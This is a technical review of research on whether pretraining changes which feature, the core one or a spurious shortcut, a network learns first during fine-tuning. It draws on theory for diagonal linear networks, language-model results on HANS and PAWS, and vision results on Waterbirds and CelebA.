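The penalty βᵢ²/|πᵢ| is the same as the one for frozen features with availability |πᵢ|. For the same βᵢ, a feature with ten times the pretrained weight has one tenth the penalty. The two-number model therefore describes full fine-tuning well when the network reuses its features, but poorly when it learns them from scratch.

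A network reuses its pretrained features if, at the start of pretraining, the first layer had larger weights than the second and the overall scale was small. If the first layer's weights started much smaller than the second's, they remain relatively small after pretraining. Resetting the second layer then leaves a network with small weights throughout, which tends to learn a few features from scratch. Large starting weights, or a large new scale for the second layer, lead to the third penalty. Someone who downloads a pretrained model can choose only the scale of the new layer, because the other settings were fixed before pretraining.

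Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network can't both depend fully on its pretrained features and have the strongest preference for using few of them. An intermediate regime does some of both, and it works well when the new task needs only a subset of the pretrained features. A network that has learned both birds and backgrounds and now needs only birds fits this description fairly well. But the preference for few features does not by itself favour the right ones. When both features fit the available data almost equally well, the choice may depend on which one pretraining made easier to use.

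The evidence from larger networks is more about weight scales than shortcuts. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this for fifty random pairs. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, though the ranking of individual scales was not always consistent. They did not control which features the tasks shared, and they did not plant a shortcut whose learning order they could track.

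### True and false features get the same head start

*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, September 2026) keeps the network's pretrained output instead of resetting it. The paper analyzes the whole course of fine-tuning, in the limit where the two weights of each feature have nearly equal size, so it gives more information about the order in which features are learned.

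In that limit, each feature has a running total of the data's pull on it. A feature that pretraining left unused starts at 0, and the network begins to use it when the total reaches +1 or −1. A feature inherited from pretraining starts at +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weight, so the network can use it at once. If the inherited sign is wrong for the new task, the total has to change by 2, and the network learns that feature later than one it had never used.

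We can apply these rules to one core feature and one shortcut of equal strength, with p = 0.95:

| Inherited from pretraining | Core feature enters | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | At time 1 | Never enters, because its total has reached only 0.9 when the core feature explains every label |
| Core feature | At once | Never enters |
| Shortcut | At about time 5.3 | In use from the start |
| Both | At once | Available from the start, but the best fit gives it no weight |

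When the network inherits only the shortcut, it first fits the labels as well as the shortcut allows, with a weight of 0.9. The pull on the core feature then drops from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the core feature takes more than five times as long to enter. Qiu and colleagues derived the same factor, 4p(1 − p), for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining can therefore give the shortcut its lead before fine-tuning begins, and the core feature then slows down just as it does from random weights. When the network inherits both features, the limit compresses the initial fit into a single instant, and which feature leads within that instant depends on the sizes of their pretrained weights, as in the growth formula above.

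The penalty in this limit explains why inheritance does not favour a feature for being the core one. A new feature with weight β incurs a penalty of |β|. An inherited feature incurs no penalty if its weight keeps the pretrained sign and a penalty of 2|β| if the sign reverses. The penalty does not depend on whether the new task needs the feature, so Declèves and colleagues conclude that inherited true and false features get the same treatment, which leaves only the fine-tuning data to separate them.

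How much data that takes depends on what pretraining got wrong. Without noise in the labels, the number of examples sufficient for exact recovery grows as

s + f + m log d

where s is the number of features that the task needs, f the number of inherited false features, m the number of needed features that are missing or have the wrong sign, and d the number of all features. A missing true feature is more expensive than an inherited false one, because the network has to find it among all d candidates.

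Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on noisy labels, if stopped at the right time, finds all the needed features before it picks up any new false ones. However, false features inherited from pretraining may remain, and in general more data does not guarantee their removal. These features have no real relation to the label, because the proof assumes that features are independent. A shortcut that agrees with 95% of the labels does predict the label, so I expect it to be at least as hard to remove, though the theorem does not cover correlated features.

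## Which feature do pretrained language models learn first?

Language models are useful for testing how pretraining affects the order in which features are learned, because researchers can fine-tune models of similar design that were pretrained on very different amounts of text. When fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT learned a shortcut first and later learned the core feature, but only partly. On simpler grammar tasks, heavily pretrained models sometimes used the core feature even when nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured it.

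### Word overlap as a shortcut

Besides negation words, another well-known shortcut in MultiNLI is word overlap. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from it, as "The doctor mentioned the manager" follows from "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran". The shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the second is "The manager saw the tourists", which does not follow.

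Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted 2,380 MultiNLI training pairs with complete overlap. In 2,139 of these, the first sentence entails the second, so p is about 0.90 where the shortcut is present. Such pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, whereas every Waterbirds image has a background. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably also help teach the shortcut.

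McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test set in 2019 to expose models that rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. It has 30,000 template-generated pairs with high overlap, half of which are entailments. A model that used only overlap would label every pair an entailment and score 50%.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI for up to 20 epochs and tested them on HANS. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

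| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS non-entailments, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 0% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the HANS score. If a model gets 62.5% of all pairs right, including every entailment, it must get 25% of the non-entailments (the minority examples here) right. Any mistakes on entailments would raise that figure. By the end of fine-tuning, only RoBERTa-large had certainly passed the 50% mark at which the core feature overtakes the shortcut.

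### Learning from counterexamples

Pretraining could improve HANS accuracy by making models ignore overlap from the start, or by helping them learn more from the few training pairs that have high overlap but no entailment. To separate these explanations, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect.

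That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 non-entailments with complete overlap that Tu and colleagues counted. (Zhang and Pavlick found 241, presumably because they matched words differently.) The models therefore seem to have learned from partial counterexamples too.

Results for different kinds of HANS pair suggest the same conclusion. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are lexical overlap pairs, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. BERT-base scored 75.8% on HANS pairs of this kind, but 52.7% on pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as in the example about the tourists. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the first kind and 63.9% on the second.

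The counterexamples also took longer to learn. For this comparison, Tu and colleagues counted all non-entailments with at least 80% overlap as minority examples. When they fine-tuned BERT-base, the training loss on these examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. On held-out data, accuracy on minority examples levelled off around epoch 10, and average accuracy around epoch 5.

As in the two-number model, a minority loss that falls slowly doesn't prove that the model learned the shortcut first. The HANS scores are more informative. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to 84.0% on MultiNLI, nearly the same as Tu and colleagues, but their model scored only 53.8% on HANS. Tu and colleagues attribute their own higher HANS score to longer fine-tuning. So BERT-base was good at the task on average while it still got most counterexamples wrong, and it improved on them later. Pretraining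 made the counterexamples more useful, but the model still learned the shortcut first.

Because of this delay, anyone who stops training when average accuracy levels off will stop before the model has finished learning from the minority examples. The delay also makes it plausible to look for minority examples among a model's early errors, or among "forgettable" examples, which the model gets right and later gets wrong again.

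### Where pretraining helped much less

The same models made little progress on PAWS, a test set for paraphrase detection. The training data, Quora Question Pairs, contain 364,000 pairs of questions. The shortcut is to call two questions paraphrases if they use exactly the same words. This fails on PAWS pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which use the same words but have different meanings.

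Compared with random starting weights, pretraining raised BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs from 83.0% to 90.8%, but its PAWS score fell from 40.6% to 36.1%. RoBERTa-base, the best of the pretrained models, reached only 42.6% on PAWS.

Tu and colleagues found two likely reasons. The Quora data contain only 247 counterexamples of this kind, and the pattern is harder to learn. When they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 HANS examples, all the models quickly reached 100%, but with the same number of PAWS examples, the models struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average and have more complex syntax.

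In a further experiment, training BERT-base on other sentence-pair datasets alongside the Quora data raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Accuracy fell to 38.2% when the researchers deleted 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, but only to 44.3% when they deleted 228 random pairs instead. The extra datasets therefore helped mainly by improving what the model learned from a few hundred examples out of 364,000.

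### Predicting which feature a model will use

The number of counterexamples and the difficulty of the core feature both affected these results, but researchers cannot vary the two separately in natural datasets. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) varied them separately using artificial tasks. They measured a feature's extractability by its description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the feature's value for every example to someone who already has the inputs.

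The calculation splits the examples into successively longer blocks. For each block, the researcher trains a classifier on all the earlier blocks and records the probability q that it gives to each correct label. The description length is

L = sum of −log₂ q over all examples

Encoding a binary label takes one bit if the model guesses at random, almost none if it confidently predicts the right label, and more than one if it confidently predicts the wrong label. Suppose a model guesses until it has seen 50 examples of one feature and is then confidently right every time. Encoding 2,000 labels then takes about 50 bits. If the model needs 500 examples to learn another feature, encoding the labels takes about 500 bits. Description length is therefore shorter for features that the model learns quickly.

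Lovering and colleagues measured description length by training the whole network, including the pretrained layers. Their measure therefore reflects how fast fine-tuning would learn each feature on its own more closely than a linear decoder's accuracy does. They define relative extractability as the shortcut's description length divided by the core feature's, so a value above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

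They first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. When the core feature was whether the number 1 appeared, it was about as easy to extract as the shortcut, and the network learned to rely on it with counterexamples making up only 0.1% of the data. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, it was much harder to extract, with a description length about a thousand times that of the shortcut. The network then failed to rely on it even with a large share of counterexamples.

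In the next experiments, pretrained language models had to decide whether English sentences were grammatical. The experiments used 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the shortcut is the presence of a negation word, and the core feature is whether that word is in the right place to permit "ever". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although both contain a negation word.

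For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 examples in which the two always agreed. They then added counterexamples that had the shortcut but not the core feature, at shares from 0% to 50%, which lowers p from 1 to 0.5. They recorded the smallest share at which the model became almost perfect on such counterexamples.

The model needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, relative extractability predicted the outcome better than the extractability of either feature alone.

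When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even at p = 1, where the shortcut predicted every training label just as well. This is evidence that pretraining can reverse the preference for a shortcut. But Lovering and colleagues measured only what models did after training, not which feature drove their predictions first. They also note that they did not show that extractability causes models to use a feature, which would require changing extractability and observing the result.

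### How the preference changes with more pretraining

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came closer to such an intervention in *Learning Which Features Matter* by varying the amount of pretraining. They pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one task, the linguistic feature was whether the main verb ended in "-ing" and the surface feature was whether the sentence contained "the". They then tested each model on sentences where the two features conflicted to see which rule it had learned. The training labels fit either rule, so treating the linguistic feature as the core feature was the researchers' choice.

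Separate tests showed that most models could learn either feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. The exceptions were two of the four linguistic features, which models trained on less than 100 million words handled poorly. Even so, all the models trained on up to 1 billion words generally chose the surface feature when both were available. They needed counterexamples to switch, and fewer of them after more pretraining:

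| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | None on some tasks, 0.1% on others |

With 10,000 training examples, 0.1% is 10 sentences. RoBERTa-base usually didn't rely on the word "the", even without any counterexamples, but it still relied on the surface feature in many other tasks. Most of the models made little use of sentence length, while capitalization competed strongly with every linguistic feature. Pretraining makes some surface features much easier to use than others, so knowing that a feature is a shortcut isn't enough to predict whether it will be learned first.

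The results suggest that a model learns a feature long before it learns to prefer it. They also help explain why RoBERTa could prefer grammatical features here and still make many mistakes on HANS. Warstadt and colleagues point out that entailment depends on syntax, word meaning and world knowledge, so models probably need more pretraining to prefer it over word overlap.

### Reinforcement learning

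Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text and receives a reward instead of a correct label. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' approach to this setting with GPT-2. The model continued film reviews and was rewarded for writing positive text when the prompt contained the core feature and negative text when it didn't.

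In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The core feature was a rating above six, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. Across tasks, the models relied more on the core feature when it was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. They needed no counterexamples to rely on the easiest core feature. For harder ones, they needed counterexample shares of 1%, 5% and, in a task that required counting spaces, 50%.

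A model could earn a high reward on counterexamples without learning the core feature. When counterexamples were common in the space-counting task, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that had both the core feature and the shortcut. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which is the right response to every counterexample. Their results exclude runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature.

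### Decoding and fine-tuning can favour different features

Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, suggest that linear decoders can only roughly predict which feature fine-tuning will pick up. Better predictions would be useful because linear decoders take less compute than fine-tuning. The researchers paired 37 features of a text, such as being in Spanish, containing code or stating falsehoods. For each pair, they made the features coincide perfectly in training, for example with Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code.

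The researchers trained one set of classifiers by fine-tuning the whole model and another by fitting linear probes to its frozen activations, averaged over each passage. In both cases, a single strength score per feature predicted the winner of most contests between features. When they held out a pair and predicted its winner from the scores, they were right 92% of the time for fine-tuning and 97% for probes.

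But the two sets of scores agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.63. A probe's preference depended mainly on how far each feature moved the average activations, much as the frozen two-number model predicts. Fine-tuning was far more sensitive to small marks, such as a random string inserted once in a passage, than these averages suggest. Some of the disagreement came from where the researchers measured the activations. Changes at the final token, where the model gives its answer, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the fine-tuning scores.

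Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely affected the probe. An AI system carried out most of this work, and the person who wrote it up expects at least one of the conclusions to be wrong, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the main result holds, a linear classifier on frozen representations could rely on one feature while a model with all its layers trained relies on another. Lovering and colleagues' measure avoids part of this problem because it involves training the whole network.

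### Larger language models

Recent studies of larger models mostly report accuracy at the end of training, which is better evidence of which feature a model ends up relying on than of which it learns first. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, instead tracked performance on several test sets during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion, using only 128 MultiNLI examples.

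At their best checkpoints on MultiNLI, the largest OPT model averaged 89.0% on MultiNLI and 59.3% on HANS, and the largest OLMo2 model averaged 87.4% and 61.5%. By either count above, a random sample of 128 MultiNLI pairs would on average contain far fewer than one non-entailment with complete overlap. These models therefore had almost no direct counterexamples to learn from, and their size did not make up for that.

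OPT's scores on the various test sets fluctuated more during fine-tuning than OLMo2's. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether checkpoints that did unusually well on one test set, given their MultiNLI accuracy, also did well on another, and found no consistent pattern across models. Progress on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts in general. Accuracy on HANS also rose as BERT was fine-tuned, whereas minority accuracy on CivilComments can fall.

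A better-performing model can still be wrong on most counterexamples. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, under a method labelled "Prompt", scored 91.7% on MultiNLI, higher than any model that Tu and colleagues tested. On HANS, it was right on 98.9% of the entailments but only 42.3% of the non-entailments.

Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on varying amounts of MultiNLI, then on generated sentence pairs that contained no counterexamples to the shortcut, because every entailment had complete lexical overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS non-entailments with lexical overlap fell towards zero. The researchers did not filter the generated labels for quality, so some may have been wrong, which would have made the core feature less useful. Still, the experiment shows that a large pretrained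 model can stop relying on a core feature when the shortcut predicts the labels in new data well enough.

The outcome is less predictable across a wider range of tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. Raising the share of training examples with a spurious correlation from 10% to 90% often reduced performance, and no method was best in every case.

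Pretraining may affect the order in another way when a model learns to write text rather than classify it. The shortcut can then be a property of the output, such as a harmful persona that accompanies insecure code in the training examples. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the loss into one part for the task and another for the spurious property given the task. If the pretrained model gives that property a probability of 0.01, the property's part of the loss starts at 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The gradient is larger for a less likely property, so pretraining could speed up the learning of a shortcut by giving it a low probability. The paper assumes this in order to detect shortcuts, and does not establish which feature models learn first.

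Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtracted the starting weights of instruction-tuned language models from the fine-tuned weights, split the difference into components ranked by size, and removed the smaller ones. On CivilComments, this cut the accuracy gap associated with the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the larger components held most of what the models had learned about the task. That would be consistent with the core feature dominating fine-tuning, but a component's final size does not show when the model learned it.

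## Which feature do pretrained image models learn first?

Pretrained image models also differ in which feature they learn first during fine-tuning. In one direct comparison, starting from ImageNet weights reversed the order, so that the model learned the core feature first. But on Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights still learns the background first. Few vision studies measure this order. Most report only a model's accuracy after fine-tuning, and they disagree about whether pretraining protects against shortcuts at all. Differences in the number of minority examples in the fine-tuning data can explain much of the disagreement.

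### Measurements taken during fine-tuning

The clearest comparison comes from *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and another from ImageNet weights on photographs of dogs and cats, with the animal's colour as the shortcut. It used 500 training images to measure how available colour and species were in each network. In the network trained from scratch, colour was more available than species both early and late in training, while in the pretrained network species was consistently more available. On test images, the predictions of the network trained from scratch depended on colour, and those of the pretrained network depended more on species.

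This is a very favourable case for pretraining, because ImageNet includes labelled dogs and cats. ImageNet also includes dozens of kinds of bird, yet the pretrained ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds still relied on the background after one epoch. A likely reason is that the background is also highly available. It fills much of each image, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on features that cover a larger area.

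Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) tracked a pretrained vision transformer as it was fine-tuned on Waterbirds in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others. The average training loss was close to zero after 20 epochs, but the loss on minority examples took 40 epochs to level off. On test images, average accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs and minority accuracy after 50.

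Tu and colleagues saw a similar lag in BERT. That lag alone doesn't prove that BERT learned the shortcut first either, because we can't tell from when the curves level off whether it initially got most minority examples wrong.

There is indirect evidence of a reversed order for CLIP. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and it can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by comparing it with the names of the classes. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) used those names to set the starting weights of CLIP's last layer, then fine-tuned the whole model on ImageNet photographs with an added coloured tint that often indicated the class.

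After light fine-tuning, with few epochs or a low learning rate, CLIP was more accurate when the tints changed than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Little of this advantage remained with the settings that gave the best ordinary accuracy. We would expect this if CLIP's predictions were based on the objects from the start and the tint influenced them more later. However, the evidence comes from comparing runs with different settings, and the lightly tuned models were generally less accurate on both kinds of test data.

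In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) similarly found that models pretrained on larger datasets were unusually robust to unfamiliar data partway through fine-tuning, but lost this advantage by the time training converged. They studied changes in the data generally, so the loss of robustness need not come from a shortcut.

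*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that gender became harder to decode from many models as they trained on CelebA, while on Waterbirds the background became neither consistently easier nor consistently harder to decode. A pretrained model that comes to rely on the background may therefore be using a feature it already had rather than learning a new one.

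*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data to test directly whether learning the core feature first helps. It trained small networks on complex features alone, then on data that also contained a simpler feature. The initial training reduced the networks' extreme preference for the simpler feature, but only somewhat.

### The case for broad pretraining

Most vision research measures models at the end of training rather than tracking which feature they learn first. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) calls worst-group accuracy the standard metric for shortcut reliance. Work on newer models also tends to use final accuracy. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports final accuracy for linear classifiers on frozen features from DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels.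 *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses accuracy to rank CLIP, DINOv2 and three other pretrained networks on Waterbirds and similar datasets.

By this measure, broad pretraining helps a great deal on Waterbirds. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which they put at 12.8 million images. The transformer ViT-B/16 reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy. BiT-M-R50x3, a convolutional network (the family that includes ResNets) with more than twice as many parameters, reached 80.5%. They also pasted the same birds onto both kinds of background. When ViT-B/16 classified a bird correctly on one background, it was also correct on the other background 93.9% of the time.

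With the smaller ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, a transformer of the same design reached only 44.6%. Its pretraining had also used different data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), so the size of the dataset was not the only difference. In an expanded version of the paper, Ghosal and Li (2023) compared twelve architectures, each pretrained on either dataset. The larger one gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds every time, by between 6 and 28 percentage points. The table shows eight of them:

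| Network | Type | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 50.7% | 78.5% |
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| DeiT-III-Small | Transformer | 65.1% | 76.2% |
| BiT-R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 63.2% | 69.6% |

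All of these networks labelled every training image correctly, so they differed only on new images. Three transformers and three convolutional networks without pretraining also labelled every training image correctly, but none scored above 0.1% on the worst group. The convolutional networks averaged 54% to 59% on test images. A classifier that used only the background would get 50%, because each class appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set. The transformers averaged 63% to 73%, perhaps because they also favoured landbirds, the more common class.

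ImageNet-21k has more images and many more categories than ImageNet-1k, so these comparisons don't show whether a model needs broad pretraining or just more pictures of birds. Fine-tuning choices can matter more than the pretraining set. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered the worst-group accuracy of BiT-R50x1 from 75.1% to 40.8%, although it slightly helped DeiT-III-Small.

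On CelebA, Ghosal and Li used grey hair as the label instead of blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. DeiT-III-Base scored 87.2% with the smaller pretraining set and 93.7% with the larger one. The results for the three convolutional networks are less certain because they differ between versions of the paper. In the 2022 version, two of the networks did better with the smaller set. The 2023 version reports lower figures for those two, and all three did better with the larger set.

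### Learning from a few dozen birds

Ghosal and Li attribute the benefit of pretraining to better generalization from minority examples, as Tu and colleagues had done for language models. To test this, they removed some of the 56 images of waterbirds on land from the training set. Worst-group accuracy fell for both a transformer and a convolutional network, but the transformer did better however many images they removed. The convolutional network was close to random guessing once 90% were gone.

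They also shrank all four groups by the same proportion. With a quarter of the training images, the worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Base fell from 82.5% to 71.7%, and with a tenth it fell to 60.6%. For BiT-M-R50x3, it fell from 80.5% to 62.1% with a quarter and 52.2% with a tenth. The smallest training set had only 5 waterbirds on land and 20 landbirds on water, but p was still about 95%.

This result shows why final accuracy is a poor guide to learning order. The two-number model would predict the same order for all three training sets, since p and the pretrained weights were unchanged. Yet worst-group accuracy fell by more than 20 points because the networks had fewer minority examples to learn from. Good pretrained features alone don't explain the benefit either, since a linear classifier trained on the skewed data with frozen ViT-B/16 features reached only 68.3%.

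### The case against

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct biases in that data.

Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, which amounts to training a single layer on fixed features. Suppose that the training inputs vary in only some of the possible directions, which together form a subspace W. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights, so training can change the weights only within W. Within W, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. This gives

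final weights = w* + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W

where w* depends only on the training data. Pretraining therefore affects the final model only on inputs that differ from the training data in directions outside W.

In the two-number model with equally strong features, bird and background always agree if p = 1, so training can change the sum of their weights but not the difference. On a test image where the two conflict, the output is the label times the difference between the core feature's weight and the shortcut's weight. The pretrained weights therefore determine whether the model gets this image right. If the training set contains even one minority example, the inputs vary in both directions, and the final weights no longer depend on the starting weights.

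The theorem describes only the end of training, so pretraining could still reverse the order in which the model learns the features. The theorem also assumes fixed features.

### Testing the argument on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on changed data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. The prediction comes from a trend fitted to models trained from scratch. Suppose that models trained from scratch typically score 40% on the changed data if their ordinary accuracy is 90%, and 50% if it is 94%. A pretrained model with 94% ordinary accuracy and 50% accuracy on the changed data does better on both measures than the 90% models, but its effective robustness is zero because the trend already predicts 50%.

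They built four versions of ImageNet. In two of them, every kind of test image also appeared in training, but in different proportions. In one of these two, half of the training images had a tint specific to their class and the rest had random tints, so p was about 0.5. Because there are 1,000 classes, such a tint is still a strong clue to the class. The test images all had random tints. In the other, classes that were common in training were rare in testing, and vice versa.

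The other two versions added new kinds of image at test time, either with tints absent from training or upside down. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained transformer, AugReg, on all four versions. Both models had substantial effective robustness to the new kinds of image, but almost none when only the proportions changed. Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning the whole model, a method meant to preserve pretrained features, did not help with the changed proportions.

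Cohen-Wang and colleagues found similar evidence on existing test sets when they compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained only on ImageNet. On a new set of photographs that closely resembles ImageNet, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 percentage points. On sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more with images that looked unlike ImageNet photographs than with those that could pass for them. The second group was small, with 162 sketches and 588 renditions.

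### Why the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how robustness is measured. Ghosal and Li count any gain in worst-group accuracy, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues subtract the gain that normally accompanies better average accuracy. A model that improves on all examples, including minority ones, could look robust by the first measure but not by the second.

The share of minority examples also matters. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the tint shortcut, effective robustness stayed near zero except at p = 0.9, where it was higher. They suggest that images with random tints had become so rare that the model almost had to extrapolate to them, and pretraining helps with extrapolation. They offer the same explanation for Tu and colleagues' findings. Waterbirds, at p = 0.95, is closer to this exception than to the main experiment.

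The two-number model supports this explanation. Suppose that the features are equally strong and that pretraining gives minority examples a margin of D₀ before fine-tuning begins. After time t,

minority margin = 1 − (1 − D₀) × exp(−2(1 − p)t)

The influence of D₀ fades at a rate of 1 when p = 0.5, but only 0.1 when p = 0.95. A head start from pretraining therefore lasts ten times as long on Waterbirds as on balanced data. The theorem implies that it eventually disappears, but fine-tuning may stop well before then.

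Results on CelebA also fit this pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that CLIP fine-tuned on the full dataset had very little effective robustness over networks trained from scratch. Blond men are a small share of CelebA, but its training set still contains far more of them than the Waterbirds training set contains waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that pretraining helped much less on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

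### Fine-tuning on 64 photographs

If pretraining can supply what a small dataset lacks, it may be better to fine-tune on a few unbiased examples than on many biased ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA. They used an image-editing model on photographs of women to change blond hair to brown or black, and other hair to blond, and kept only the changes to the hair. Each original and its edited copy had opposite labels, so neither age nor hairstyle could predict the label.

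After fine-tuning on just 64 of these edited images, CLIP had high accuracy and high effective robustness, and it was more robust than after fine-tuning on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also became more robust, but needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. CLIP also generalized better to men, although the fine-tuning images showed only women.

In the two-number model, the edited pairs reduce the shortcut's predictiveness to zero, so the core feature is learned first however available the shortcut is. Pretraining still matters because it makes hair colour available enough for a model to learn the task from so few images. The editing helped but was not essential, since 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also produced an accurate and robust model.

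Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined pretraining with last-layer retraining on satellite images. The two methods corrected largely different errors, which supports their view that pretraining and bias correction solve separate problems.

### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

Pretraining can also give a model the shortcut. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) created such a case by pretraining a ResNet-50 to classify the gender of people in CelebA. For comparison, they pretrained three other networks to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 images to recognize one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes.

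Bias here means a difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the model wrongly labels as having it. A large difference suggests that the model uses gender as a clue. After fine-tuning, the network pretrained on gender was the most biased of the four networks for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags). For the other seven, at least one other network was equally or more biased.

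The inherited shortcut mattered more when gender was a better predictor of the attribute in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. These factors correspond respectively to predictiveness and availability in the two-number model. The evidence is fairly thin, with 22 observations from 11 attributes, but both effects are in the direction the two-number model predicts.

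The difference between the networks disappeared with about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to recognize and more strongly correlated with gender. Networks trained from scratch were less biased when data were scarce, but also much less accurate. All of these measurements come from the end of fine-tuning, so they show how much data it takes for the inherited shortcut to stop mattering, but not which feature each network used first.

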